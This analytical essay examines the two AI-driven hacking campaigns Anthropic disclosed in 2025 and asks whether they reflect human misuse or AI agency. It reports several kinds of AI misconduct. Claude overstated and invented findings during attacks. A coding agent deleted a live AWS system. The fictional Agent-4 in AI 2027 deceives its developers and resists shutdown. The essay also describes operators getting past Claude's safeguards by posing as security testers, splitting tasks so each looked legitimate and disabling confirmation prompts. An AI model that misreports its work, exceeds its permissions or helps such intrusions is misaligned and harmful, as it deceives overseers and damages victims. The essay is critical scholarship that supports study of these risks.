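# Cyber campaigns carried out mostly by AI: human misuse, AI agency, or both

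## The tool view, the agent view and the harms each predicts

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed two hacking operations in which its product Claude Code did most of the work of breaking into the victims' networks. One was criminal, and Anthropic attributed the other to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People chose the targets and gave approvals along the way. Someone who regards AI as a tool can point out that these people wanted something from the victims and used AI to get it, while someone who expects AI systems to act in their own right can point out that the AI carried out the steps of each intrusion with little supervision. Both descriptions fit the facts, so the campaigns are evidence for or against either view only to the extent that the view predicted something definite.

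An intrusion is a break-in to a computer network, and security staff usually divide it into stages. During reconnaissance, the attacker learns which of the victim's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who works there. The attacker then gets in through a flaw in that software, a stolen password or an employee who opens a malicious attachment. The first machine is seldom the valuable one, so the attacker moves on to other machines and accounts in the network, often collecting passwords on the way. This is called lateral movement. Exfiltration, which means copying the stolen data out of the victim's systems, comes late, though an extortionist sends a ransom demand afterwards. Every stage involves a lot of tedious trial and error and a few decisions that matter far more, such as whom to attack and what to take.

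An agentic coding tool is well suited to the dull work. It is an AI model that can run commands on a computer, read the results and continue by itself. Programmers use such tools, including Claude Code, to build and repair software. A simple chatbot returns text and waits, whereas a coding tool keeps issuing commands, taking earlier output into account, until the task seems finished or it needs a person's input. The model runs within a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model its tools, keeps its records and sequences its tasks. A scaffold can start ten copies of a model at once and feed the results of one into the next. An AI that seems to continue unprompted may therefore be following a schedule that somebody set up beforehand.

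Lawyers and engineers call such systems AI agents, which can cause confusion. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents as systems that can act independently in pursuit of complex goals with only limited human oversight. A system can meet that definition and still be perfectly obedient. The agent view is a further claim about where the goals come from, so someone can agree that Claude Code is an agent without holding that view.

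### The tool view

The best-known statement of the tool view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and compare it with electricity and the internet. They intend this as a forecast and a recommendation as well as a description. To argue that control is possible, they distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. They accept that capability will probably keep growing but deny that power must grow with it, because the people who deploy a system can restrict its access, audit and monitor what it does, build in automatic stops and keep the consequential decisions for themselves. They put little faith in having a person approve every action, which they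 expect to become rubber-stamping or to lose out to something less safe.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay's concern about cyberattacks is misuse, meaning harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. In its phishing example, an attacker has an AI scan social media profiles, pick out employees who have published personal details, write each of them a convincing message, and exploit the accounts of those who give up their passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these tasks is malicious in itself and that the harm comes from their combination, which exists only in the attacker's "orchestration code" (the scaffold). A model asked to write one persuasive email has no information that would distinguish marketing from fraud. They conclude that training models to refuse can never be the primary defence, and that defenders should concentrate on protecting the targets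 of attacks, with mail filters, browser protections, staff training and AI that finds flaws before attackers do.

The example carries over less well to a full intrusion. Exploiting an account with a stolen password is hard to describe as an innocent task, even in isolation. An agentic coding tool carrying out a multi-stage attack also reads the victim's files and error messages as it goes, so it has far more context than a model that writes one email. An attacker can remove that context by splitting the job into small pieces for separate copies of the model, which is the sort of orchestration that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. How much context the model had therefore depends on the particular scaffold and can't be settled by a general argument. Their analysis also excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities, and a state-sponsored operation is at least close to that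 category.

They do discuss misalignment, which they define as AI acting against the intent of its developer or user. It differs from misuse in that no user means harm. They class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that further research could still show the true risk to be zero. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody trusted it with more. In a guide to the essay, published in September 2025 in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they claim more boldly that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this does not even look especially hard. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists the claim that control is sufficient without alignment among six theses it rejects.

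### The agent view

Those opponents had published a scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), in the same month as the original essay. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI models surpass people at one kind of work after another. The scenario was their best guess, and they considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level general AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

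In *AI 2027*, humans order much of the hacking and choose its aims. Training OpenBrain's model Agent-1 to write code and use the web also makes it a good hacker. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers but can run in thousands of copies. China's leaders order their spies to steal Agent-2, and the spies use an insider's administrator credentials to copy it in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. The American president responds with cyberattacks on the Chinese developer.

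AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, adds an account of how an AI system could come to have aims of its own. In its scenario, OpenBrain writes rules for its models and trains them to follow those rules. But most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks, and it can reward honesty only where someone can check the answer. The finished model has whatever dispositions scored best, and these may not match the rules. The company's safety team learns that Agent-2 could break into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection, but AI 2027 treats this as evidence of ability only. By September 2027, Agent-4 has the inclination as well. Its copies collectively work to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and they deceive the company where that helps. Even so, Agent-4 does not break out of its datacentre. It does most tasks as instructed, runs the company's cybersecurity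 because of its superhuman hacking ability, holds back on research that might expose it, and plans a successor loyal to itself.

An AI that serves a human attacker faithfully therefore does not count against this version of the agent view. The scenario allows for both obedient hacking by early models and outward obedience by a disloyal later one. A critic may fairly reply that an intrusion does not support a hypothesis this flexible either. In the story, OpenBrain's researchers catch Agent-4 through evidence that the command logs of a criminal campaign do not contain: its performance on some safety research improves when they add noise to the model, and probes of its internal activity keep signalling deception and takeover.

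The camps also disagree less about present systems than their titles suggest. In November 2025, three of the scenario's authors wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan and Kapoor for Asterisk. They all expected AI to "mostly function as a tool" until strong AGI arrives, meaning systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans and can do virtually everything humans do. They wrote that until then AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods, a forecast that measurements of autonomy can test. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They disagree mostly about what AI will become, so a campaign from 2025 is only indirect evidence for either side.

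### Strict and loose versions

Each label covers a range of positions, and it is easy to shift between them without noticing. On the strict tool view, AI only extends human intent, so any harm traces back to a person who meant it, made a mistake or used a faulty product. The loose tool view allows AI operational autonomy, meaning it can do much of the work without step-by-step human direction, as long as the aims remain human. Narayanan and Kapoor are nearer to the loose version. They write at length about supervising highly automated systems, and they acknowledge in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, though they regard it as an engineering problem.

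The strict agent view expects advanced AI systems to form harmful goals, as Agent-4 does. The loose agent view requires only that they choose means people did not foresee. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from December 2025. According to the paper, a coding agent at the cloud company AWS had a routine bug to fix, decided that deleting and rebuilding the live system was the most efficient repair, and caused a 13-hour outage. One can find this alarming without thinking the agent had a hostile goal. Someone who holds the loose tool view would call it a malfunction, or blame whoever gave the agent permission to delete so much. In this case, the two loose views differ mainly in emphasis.

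Narayanan and Kapoor might object to intermediate positions. In their AI as Normal Technology guide, they warn that the two worldviews rest on different accounts of how technology affects society, and that mixing parts of them risks an inconsistent hodgepodge. The warning seems right for forecasts about whole economies, but it applies less to the narrower question of where the harm in one intrusion came from. Gardhouse and colleagues, for instance, hold that AI is no longer solely a tool and still count misuse by malicious people as a problem in its own right, without apparent contradiction.

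Neither camp has published predictions in the form of the table below. Its entries are inferences from the positions just described.

| Version | Who starts the harm | Who picks the target | What the AI does when the person stops directing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict tool view | A person, by intent, error or use of a faulty product | The person | Stops, or repeats its last instructions |
| Loose tool view | A person | The person, perhaps from a list that the AI drew up | Continues towards the person's aim |
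| Loose agent view | A person who sets a task, which may be harmless | Sometimes the AI, if another system offers a way to finish the task | Continues, by means the person did not foresee |
| Strict agent view | The AI system | The AI system | Pursues its own goal, perhaps as it already did in secret |

The last column is the most useful for telling the views apart, because every misuse case starts with a human attacker, whatever else is true of the AI. Suppose an attacker goes to bed and the AI spends the night breaking into the companies on the attacker's list. The strict tool view has trouble explaining this, although its defenders can answer that a scaffold with a loop in it is a human instruction too. The loose tool view predicts it. Now suppose the AI also breaks into a supplier that nobody had mentioned, because the supplier's network offers a way in. This gives the loose agent view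 some support, but how much depends on whether the attacker would have approved. Attackers tend to approve of whatever works, so a criminal operation is a poor place to look for departures, meaning actions that the operator (the person or group that set the AI its task) neither ordered nor would have approved. The strict agent view needs still stronger evidence, namely an action that served neither the operator nor the task, such as hiding stolen passwords from the operator for later use.

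### Crimes with, against and by AI

In a 2021 primer, the criminologists Hayward and Maas drew a related distinction between crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. A fraudster who has a model write phishing emails commits a crime with AI. Someone who corrupts a model's data so that it makes bad judgements commits a crime against AI. In a crime by AI, the harmful conduct is the system's own. Lemieux and Abouzeid, summarising the scheme in *Deviant Machines* (2026), note that this last category raises problems of agency and attribution that the other two do not. The 2025 campaigns qualify as crimes with AI simply because human attackers used AI to carry them out. But that category does not distinguish between AI used as a tool and AI acting as an accomplice.

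Lemieux and Abouzeid avoid calling machines criminal because crime implies intent and culpability, which they do not ascribe to AI systems. They call a system deviant when it departs from a rule, and they insist on specifying whether that rule was the user's, the developer's, or that of a third party whose machines the system touched. This is helpful when an AI breaks into a network on a criminal's orders, which violates the developer's and the victim's rules but not the criminal's. The criminal's instructions are the ones to compare the AI's conduct with when asking whose aims were at work.

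Loss of control is a separate concept, which Bollinger and colleagues apply to AI systems that operate outside human control. They describe two routes to it. In the first, an agent escapes its starting environment and acquires resources autonomously, which they judge to require abilities that current systems have not fully demonstrated. In the second, an institution deploys an agent legitimately and the agent optimises beyond the limits that people intended. Existing abilities are enough for the second route, and people make it more likely by checking a useful agent's work less and less closely and letting it make decisions they never meant to hand over. In June 2026, Bollinger and her co-authors wrote that nobody had confirmed a real incident, which is hard to reconcile with their use of the AWS outage as an instance of the pattern. In July, agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging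 Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Lemieux and Abouzeid record that no human directed the attack.

When a criminal directs Claude Code inside a victim's network, Anthropic has lost control over the use of its product and the victim has lost control over the network, but the AI is still under human control because the attacker is directing it. Loss of control over the AI begins only when the attacker is no longer directing it either. This could happen to somebody who runs an AI against twenty networks at once and approves its requests without reading them. Such an attacker is in much the same position as the inattentive institutions that Bollinger and colleagues worry about, except that a criminal is unlikely to report it when the agent goes too far.

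## Establishing who did what in the two 2025 campaigns

Working out how far a human attacker was in charge requires going through the campaign step by step and identifying who made each choice. The outcome alone may not show this, because an attacker who approves an AI's requests unread may steal the same files as one who checks every result. Nearly all the public evidence on the two 2025 campaigns comes from Anthropic, and outside researchers have complained that they can check little of it. Anthropic also sees only how people use Claude. Its records would leave out anything the attackers planned or tested elsewhere, so its accounts may understate the human share of the work.

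Anthropic assigns a GTG number to each group it catches abusing its models. The criminal operation is GTG-2002 and the espionage operation is GTG-1002. In both, the operators posed as legitimate security testers when they gave Claude tasks.

### The extortion campaign, GTG-2002

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) made the criminal case public in August 2025. Somebody had used Claude Code to break into organisations, copy their data and threaten to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic counted at least 17 organisations that the campaign may have affected in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and a defence contractor. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that the hacker appeared to be one person outside the United States, according to Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used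 AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers*. Gizmodo also reports that the operation lasted more than three months, so the total number of victims may be higher.

The criminal wrote a file of standing instructions, which Claude Code consulted in every session. It listed preferred attack methods, a routine for each newly entered network and an order of priority among targets. According to Anthropic, the file was only a guide to the criminal's preferences, and Claude Code still made tactical and strategic decisions.

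Anthropic also published a simulated summary of a session as an illustration. In it, the criminal supplies access details for company networks, asks for confidential records and ways to make money from them, and wants the AI to move on to the next victim when it finishes. The criminal has also turned off Claude Code's requests for confirmation. If that detail is accurate, Claude Code did not have to wait for permission at any set point. The criminal could still keep control by reading the output and typing new instructions, but had to do so unprompted.

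Claude Code began with reconnaissance, scanning thousands of VPN endpoints (the gateways staff use to connect to an organisation's network from outside) and writing scripts to sort the results by country and type of technology. Inside a network, it looked for the servers that hold user accounts and databases, and extracted several sets of passwords and similar credentials. It also wrote malicious software, disguised it as legitimate programs, and created new disguises when the first ones failed.

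Anthropic's descriptions of who carried out the break-ins vary. Its summary of that stage says the AI gave "direct operational support" and real-time guidance, which suggests that a person was at the keyboard and kept asking what to do next. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic writes that Claude did the "on-keyboard" work. Klein went further in an interview with The Verge, quoted by OODA Loop, saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described the extortion case as one in which people had stayed "very much in the loop directing operations". These statements are compatible if the AI took part in every stage while the criminal kept directing it within each one. That seems the most likely reading, although Anthropic doesn't say how often the criminal stepped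 in.

The AI had more freedom once it had the data. It extracted social security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents subject to American arms-export rules, then sorted them by how they might be used to make money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), a shorter account of the same cases, says that the criminal allowed Claude to decide which data to take. The word "allowed" suggests that the criminal could have taken that decision back.

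Claude Code also helped to set the ransoms by analysing the victims' stolen financial records. It drew up what it called "profit plans", which compared several ways of making money from one theft: extorting the organisation, selling its data to other criminals, or extorting the individuals whose details were in the files. It then wrote ransom notes that included the victim's exact financial figures, its number of employees and threats based on its industry's regulations. The notes appeared on the victim's machines at start-up and gave the victim 48 to 72 hours to pay, with penalties that grew with delay. Most demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher. According to Gizmodo, nobody has established how many victims paid.

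It is less clear who decided the ransom amounts. Anthropic says Claude calculated "optimal ransom amounts", while Gizmodo says it helped the attacker estimate a realistic figure. The simulated profit plan that Anthropic published supports Gizmodo's weaker description. It lists four options and ends with a recommendation, which suggests that the attacker would make the choice. An attacker who accepted every recommendation would in practice have delegated the decision to Claude, but Anthropic does not report how often this one did.

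The choice of victims was opportunistic, and no one seems to have set out to attack a particular hospital or church. Anthropic concludes that the AI made strategic and tactical decisions about targeting, exploitation and monetisation, but its evidence is much better for monetisation. For targeting, it describes a criminal who had ranked the kinds of target in writing beforehand and an AI that scanned for organisations with weak points.

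### The espionage campaign, GTG-1002, and its scaffold

Anthropic detected the second operation in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it in November. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported as many as four, some of which yielded sensitive information. Anthropic attributed the operation to the Chinese state with high confidence. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington responded that China opposes all cyberattacks and accused the United States of smearing it.

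The extortionist had used an instruction file and the ordinary Claude Code product, but this group built a scaffold. Every class of attacker Anthropic investigated has since adopted scaffolds, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein said that building the scaffold was the hardest part of the operation and that people had to do it. Once it was built, he said, an operator could enter a target and click a button to start the system.

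The scaffold gave Claude access to ordinary open-source security tools, such as network scanners, password crackers and programs for probing databases. It connected Claude to them through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other software. Anthropic found little custom malware, as the group had focused its programming on connecting existing components. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, testified to Congress that the campaign had used no fundamentally new attack techniques.

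It is harder to say which work the scaffold did and which the model did. Anthropic writes that the scaffold used Claude to break a large attack into small tasks, which went to further copies of Claude. It also writes that Claude performed specific technical actions while "orchestration logic" kept a record of the attack, managed the change from one phase to the next and collected results. The Wall Street Journal reports that a system the hackers built split up the attacks. The difference affects how much of the planning to credit to the AI, because a model that works out how to divide an attack does some of the planning itself, while a fixed program that divides every attack the same way follows its programmers' plan. Both probably happened, since the software could have fixed the order of the phases while one copy of Claude divided up the work within each phase.

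Narayanan and Kapoor's point about missing context fits this campaign fairly well, because the attackers split the work into small tasks and, according to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate by itself. The point fits the extortion campaign badly, because an AI that writes a ransom note with a deadline and a list of threats has the relevant context.

### The six phases

Anthropic divides the espionage campaign into six phases. People did most of the work in the first, choosing the organisations to attack and entering them into the system. The scaffold then assigned Claude to investigate several targets at once. Claude had almost no part in choosing the targets. This is the clearest difference from the extortion campaign, where scan results strongly influenced who became a victim.

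Claude then carried out reconnaissance, using an automated web browser and other tools to list each target's systems, study how users logged in and look for possible weaknesses. It catalogued hundreds of services and network addresses without anyone directing the search. In one of the successful intrusions, it also mapped the victim's internal network and identified the databases and other valuable systems. Separate copies of the model worked on different targets, and the scaffold tracked the progress of each attack. The operators became involved at the end, when Claude returned a list of what it had found. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude did not go on to the next step until a person had reviewed the list.

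In the third phase, Claude looked for flaws it could use and tested them. Anthropic illustrates this with a worked sequence in which Claude does one to four hours of work and the operator two to ten minutes:

1. Claude scans the target's systems and lists the services they offer.
2. It finds a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf, and researches how attackers can use it.
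3. It writes an exploit (a piece of code that takes advantage of the flaw), confirms that the exploit works, and writes a report.
4. The operator reads the findings and approves the attack.
5. Claude uses the exploit to get in, then explores the internal services it can now reach.

The one to four hours include the exploration after the approval, so they don't measure how long Claude worked before anyone reviewed its work. The operator gave that approval before the full break-in but after Claude had begun to interfere with the victim's systems. Claude had already checked for a response from the target to confirm that the exploit worked, and a security tester would need the owner's permission for that test.

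In the fourth phase, Claude collected credentials and moved laterally through the network. It searched internal services for passwords and authentication certificates, tried them on other systems, and worked out what each one opened. It used the results to map the network and the access it had gained. The scaffold carried these results from one session to the next, which allowed an attack to continue over several days.

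Anthropic gives two versions of the human role in this phase. In its overview, it writes that people authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, which implies that Claude needed approval each time. In its description of the phase, it writes that people reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems", while the AI chose its own targets within the network. Under this narrower version, Claude could move through much of the network without approval. Anthropic does not reconcile the two, but the narrower version seems closer to what happened, because Anthropic also writes that Claude tested credentials across systems as it found them.

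Claude had the most freedom in the fifth phase, data collection. In Anthropic's example, Claude spends two to six hours on a database and the operator spends five to twenty minutes. Claude logs in with stolen credentials, maps the database, and copies account details and password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords that an attacker can try to crack). It identifies the accounts with the most privileges and creates a new account as a way back in. It then downloads the complete results to a "local system", sorts them by intelligence value and writes a summary. The operator reads the summary and approves what Anthropic calls the "final exfiltration targets".

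The download is the sixth of nine steps in this list, and the approval comes after the ninth. If the local system belonged to the attackers, the data had already left the victim's network before the operator approved taking it, and the operator was only deciding what to keep. If it was a compromised machine inside the victim's network, the approval could still have stopped the theft. Anthropic does not say which it was. Elsewhere it describes the human decision as covering both the scope of exfiltration and "retention", so the operator may have decided both what to take and what to keep. Creating the extra account needed no separate approval in the example, although it would have let the attackers return even if the operator had rejected every file.

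In the sixth phase, Claude documented the attack, as it had been doing throughout. It used structured text files to record the services it discovered, the credentials it stole, the data it extracted and the progress of the attack. These files made it possible to resume after an interruption or pass the work from one operator to another, and Anthropic adds in its web summary of the case that they helped the scaffold plan the next steps. The people decided how else to use the access. Anthropic has evidence that they handed it to other teams for longer operations once the first intrusion had achieved its purpose.

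### Where the AI waited for a person

Anthropic says the operators themselves decided whether to begin exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials, and what data to take and keep. Graham listed the same three decisions in his written testimony for a December 2025 hearing, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He added that the models requested approval at these points.

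Other counts are a little higher. According to the web summary, people intervened at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". CyberScoop found at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to do more. An operator might rule on several sets of credentials in one network, and the review after reconnaissance may count separately, which would explain the extra decisions. Anthropic seems to use "campaign" to mean the attack on a single target, because it writes that operators began campaigns by entering a target. On that reading, 30 complete attacks would have needed 120 to 180 decisions. The real number must have been lower, because most of the attacks failed before the later decisions.

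These decisions took little time. Together, the two worked sequences involved three to ten hours of AI work and 7 to 30 minutes of human review, not counting the time spent building the scaffold. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work across the whole campaign, though the figure depends on what counts as work. At its busiest, Claude made several requests a second, so nobody could have approved them individually. Graham's preliminary estimate was that the AI did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager. This is a ratio of labour rather than a headcount, since Anthropic refers to operators in the plural and to further teams that received access.

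Klein gave The Wall Street Journal examples of what the operators said at the approval points. Often they just said to continue or not to continue. Sometimes they expressed doubt: "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" He presented these exchanges as evidence of how little the people did, and he was right that they put in little effort. But an operator who notices that a result looks wrong is doing more than rubber-stamping, because they have read the result and know enough to judge it.

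The timing of the work also suggests that the operators stayed close to it. According to CyberScoop, the usage logs show the group mostly active from nine to six, with no work at weekends and apparently none on a Chinese holiday. Graham testified that the operators also took lunch breaks. Anthropic cited these habits as part of its case for attributing the campaign to China, but they are also evidence of how the operators and the AI divided the work. An AI that could attack unattended for days would not have needed to stop at night or at weekends. Either it ran out of approved work when its operators went home, or they preferred not to leave it running. The logs may reflect when people gave instructions better than they reflect every action of the AI, so they are only suggestive evidence that the operators didn't leave it to break into companies overnight.

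### Invented findings

The operators had a practical reason to check Claude's results closely. Anthropic reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein said that it would report access to an internal system that it had not entered. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because people had to validate every claimed result.

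Accounts differ slightly on how often Claude made up results. In the web summary, Anthropic writes that Claude "occasionally" invented credentials, while Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the models "frequently hallucinated", a term that covered both false credentials and false claims of success. Anthropic has published no error rate, so the share of findings the operators threw out is unknown.

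Some of these errors would have surfaced without human checking. A false password fails as soon as Claude tries it, and the scaffold could have recorded the failure. A public document that Claude has labelled a secret is harder to catch, because nothing in the network contradicts the label, so somebody has to know the subject or look it up. It's hard to see how an operator could do much of that in the five to twenty minutes that Anthropic's account allows for reviewing a whole database. Perhaps the worked sequence shows an attack that went well, or perhaps the checking happened later, outside Claude, where Anthropic would not have seen it. Either way, the human share was probably larger than the two sequences imply.

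The errors may also explain some of the approval points. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude's exaggerations made human review necessary. If so, the operators might have removed some of the stops had the model been more accurate. But a supervisor at an intelligence agency may want to approve a break-in at a foreign ministry however good the software is, because it can have diplomatic consequences. The published accounts do not show which reason mattered more to this group.

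Anthropic's account of the extortion campaign doesn't mention invented findings or routine checks for them. Mistakes would have mattered there too, since a victim is unlikely to be scared into paying by a ransom note that quotes the wrong accounts.

### The two campaigns compared

Anthropic ended both operations by banning the accounts. In the espionage case, the bans began within two weeks of the first offensive activity Anthropic could confirm, and the investigation and further bans took another ten days. The table therefore lists the points at which the attackers could stop the AI separately from the bans that ended the operations.

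| | GTG-2002, extortion | GTG-1002, espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets | The criminal set priorities, and Claude Code's scans found organisations with weak points | The operators chose each organisation and entered it into the scaffold |
| Who chose the means | Claude Code, guided by the criminal's instruction file and further directions | People built the scaffold and selected its tools; Claude found flaws, wrote exploits and worked out routes through the network |
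| Who chose what to take | Claude Code, with the criminal's permission; it also proposed ransom amounts and worded the demands | Claude collected and sorted the data, and an operator approved the final selection, possibly after the download |
| Where the AI stopped for a person | At no fixed point, if Anthropic's simulated session is accurate | Before exploitation, before at least some uses of stolen credentials, and before the final choice of data |
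| What ended the campaign | Anthropic banned the accounts | Anthropic banned the accounts, though the group had apparently passed some of its access to other teams |

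## Checking how far the disclosures can be relied on

Anthropic wrote its reports on both campaigns from the records of its own product. It named none of the organisations that the espionage group attacked, so a reader can't ask a victim what happened. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (The Star, 2025) points out that Anthropic also didn't explain how it had identified the hackers. The account may still be true, since the company that runs a service is often the only one that can see how criminals use it. But the claims need sorting, because Anthropic was in a much better position to know some of them than others.

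### What the logs can show

The logs record what the operators asked Claude to do and what Claude did. They should also contain much of what the victims' systems sent back. The logs are much weaker evidence about who made the decisions.

Anthropic based its estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". It argues that the tempo proves Claude was working autonomously and not just assisting a person interactively. Requests that arrive several times a second rule out somebody typing each one. However, a scaffold that sends requests on a fixed schedule would produce the same tempo, so the speed doesn't show whether Claude or the attackers' software chose the next step. Anthropic also concluded that Claude was analysing stolen information itself, because it took in far more data than it wrote out. That seems reasonable,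 although a person asking for a one-page summary of a large database would produce the same pattern.

The security blog mbgsec asked how Anthropic arrived at the percentages, and whether they measure lines of code or the importance of the work. Anthropic gives no formula. The blog also asked how Claude could have lacked the "broader malicious context", as Anthropic claims, if Claude itself was dividing up the attack. Either the coordinating copy of Claude had more of that context than Anthropic implies, or the scaffold did more of the dividing.

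The logs also contain Claude's reports of its successes, some of which were false. An investigator who believed all of them would count too many break-ins. Anthropic says it validated a handful of intrusions, and it must have checked some of Claude's other claims to find the false ones. It doesn't describe its method, though it mentions that its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data.

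### The missing indicators

Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with a report like this. These are traces of an attack, such as network addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, which other organisations can look for in their own systems. Anthropic's November report has none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", according to CyberScoop. *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, in The Stack, quotes an offensive security specialist, writing as djnn, who said that the paper "smells like bullshit" and that little of its information is verifiable.

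The Stack contrasts Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity published a month earlier, about a suspected Chinese group that used language models. Volexity included indicators and was more careful about the role of AI. It conceded that no single piece of data could prove the use of a language model, and relied on a combination of signs, including nonsensical decisions by the attackers. But Volexity had to infer from outside what Anthropic could see in its own logs.

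Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. If so, some defenders got help, but the public still couldn't check Anthropic's account.

Publishing the indicators would have settled less than the critics suggest. A network address in a victim's records can confirm that an attack took place, but it can't show whether a person or Claude decided to try a particular password. Jen Easterly, a former director of the American government's cybersecurity agency, raised a more relevant problem. She gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, where the model had made things up or "how often humans had to intervene".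 She wanted prompts, code samples and examples of failure. Anthropic could publish edited session records with these details, though it would risk teaching other attackers. According to mbgsec, the report already gave capable hackers enough to copy the method.

### The attribution to China

The Record, in *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks*, also noted that Anthropic had not explained the link to Beijing. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He added that he couldn't disclose all the evidence. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star.

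Several researchers found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American product whose maker could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the spies wanted Anthropic to notice, as a message to Washington. This is speculation, and the behaviour may not be so strange, since OpenAI had already reported that suspected Chinese groups were using its models, which are also American.

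The attribution matters for judging the group's motives and resources, but much less for judging the AI's autonomy, because Claude's share of the work would be the same if the operators had been ordinary criminals.

### Automation that attackers already had

Beaumont also complained that the techniques were familiar. "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here," he wrote, in a post quoted in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. As an example of existing automation, heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* cites Hexstrike, a package that lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools but still needs a lot of human expertise. Researchers at New York University had also built a framework that automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a version of ChatGPT. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese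 hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, was sceptical of the 90 percent figure. She called the operation "a hybrid model" and said that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies.

These examples weaken Anthropic's claim to have found something new, but they make it easier to believe that the attackers automated most of the work. Some critics doubted even that. According to heise online, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models would give attackers 90 percent of what they wanted when everyone else had to cope with obstruction and hallucinations. The attackers may have had to cope with these problems too. Most of their attempts failed, but an attacker who tries 30 organisations needs only a few successes.

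It is harder to answer the objection that ordinary software may have done much of what Anthropic credits to Claude. The mbgsec post suggests that the reconnaissance was mostly Claude calling open-source scanners, and treats collecting passwords as a job for conventional software. It does find it impressive that Claude wrote a working exploit and continued into the victim's network. A single percentage covering all these activities is a poor measure of how much judgement the model exercised. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were trivial and that the novelty was AI largely driving the orchestration itself. He may be right, but the orchestration is the part of Anthropic's account that outsiders are least able to check.

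### Anthropic's interest in the story

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta released open models, so his employer had a stake in the argument too. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, made a more modest argument in the news outlet Semafor: the hackers' choice of Claude over a Chinese model advertised Anthropic's lead, and earlier alarming disclosures had strengthened its reputation for transparency. She also cited research suggesting that scandals make people less likely to buy from a company. Anthropic's report ends by recommending AI for cyber defence, which the company sells.

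There is a precedent for overstatement. The Stack reports that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, claimed that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws with trivial prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that, in the published example, Opus had apparently made up both the flaw and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a general audience.

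A commercial interest makes exaggeration more likely but doesn't prove that it happened. Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that Claude made things up, that most of the attacks failed or that its safeguards had let the group through, so these admissions are probably more reliable than the claims about historic firsts. Vineeta Sangaraju, of the security company Black Duck, responded to the disclosure by asking why the safeguards had been so ineffective, an awkward question for a company that markets itself on safety.

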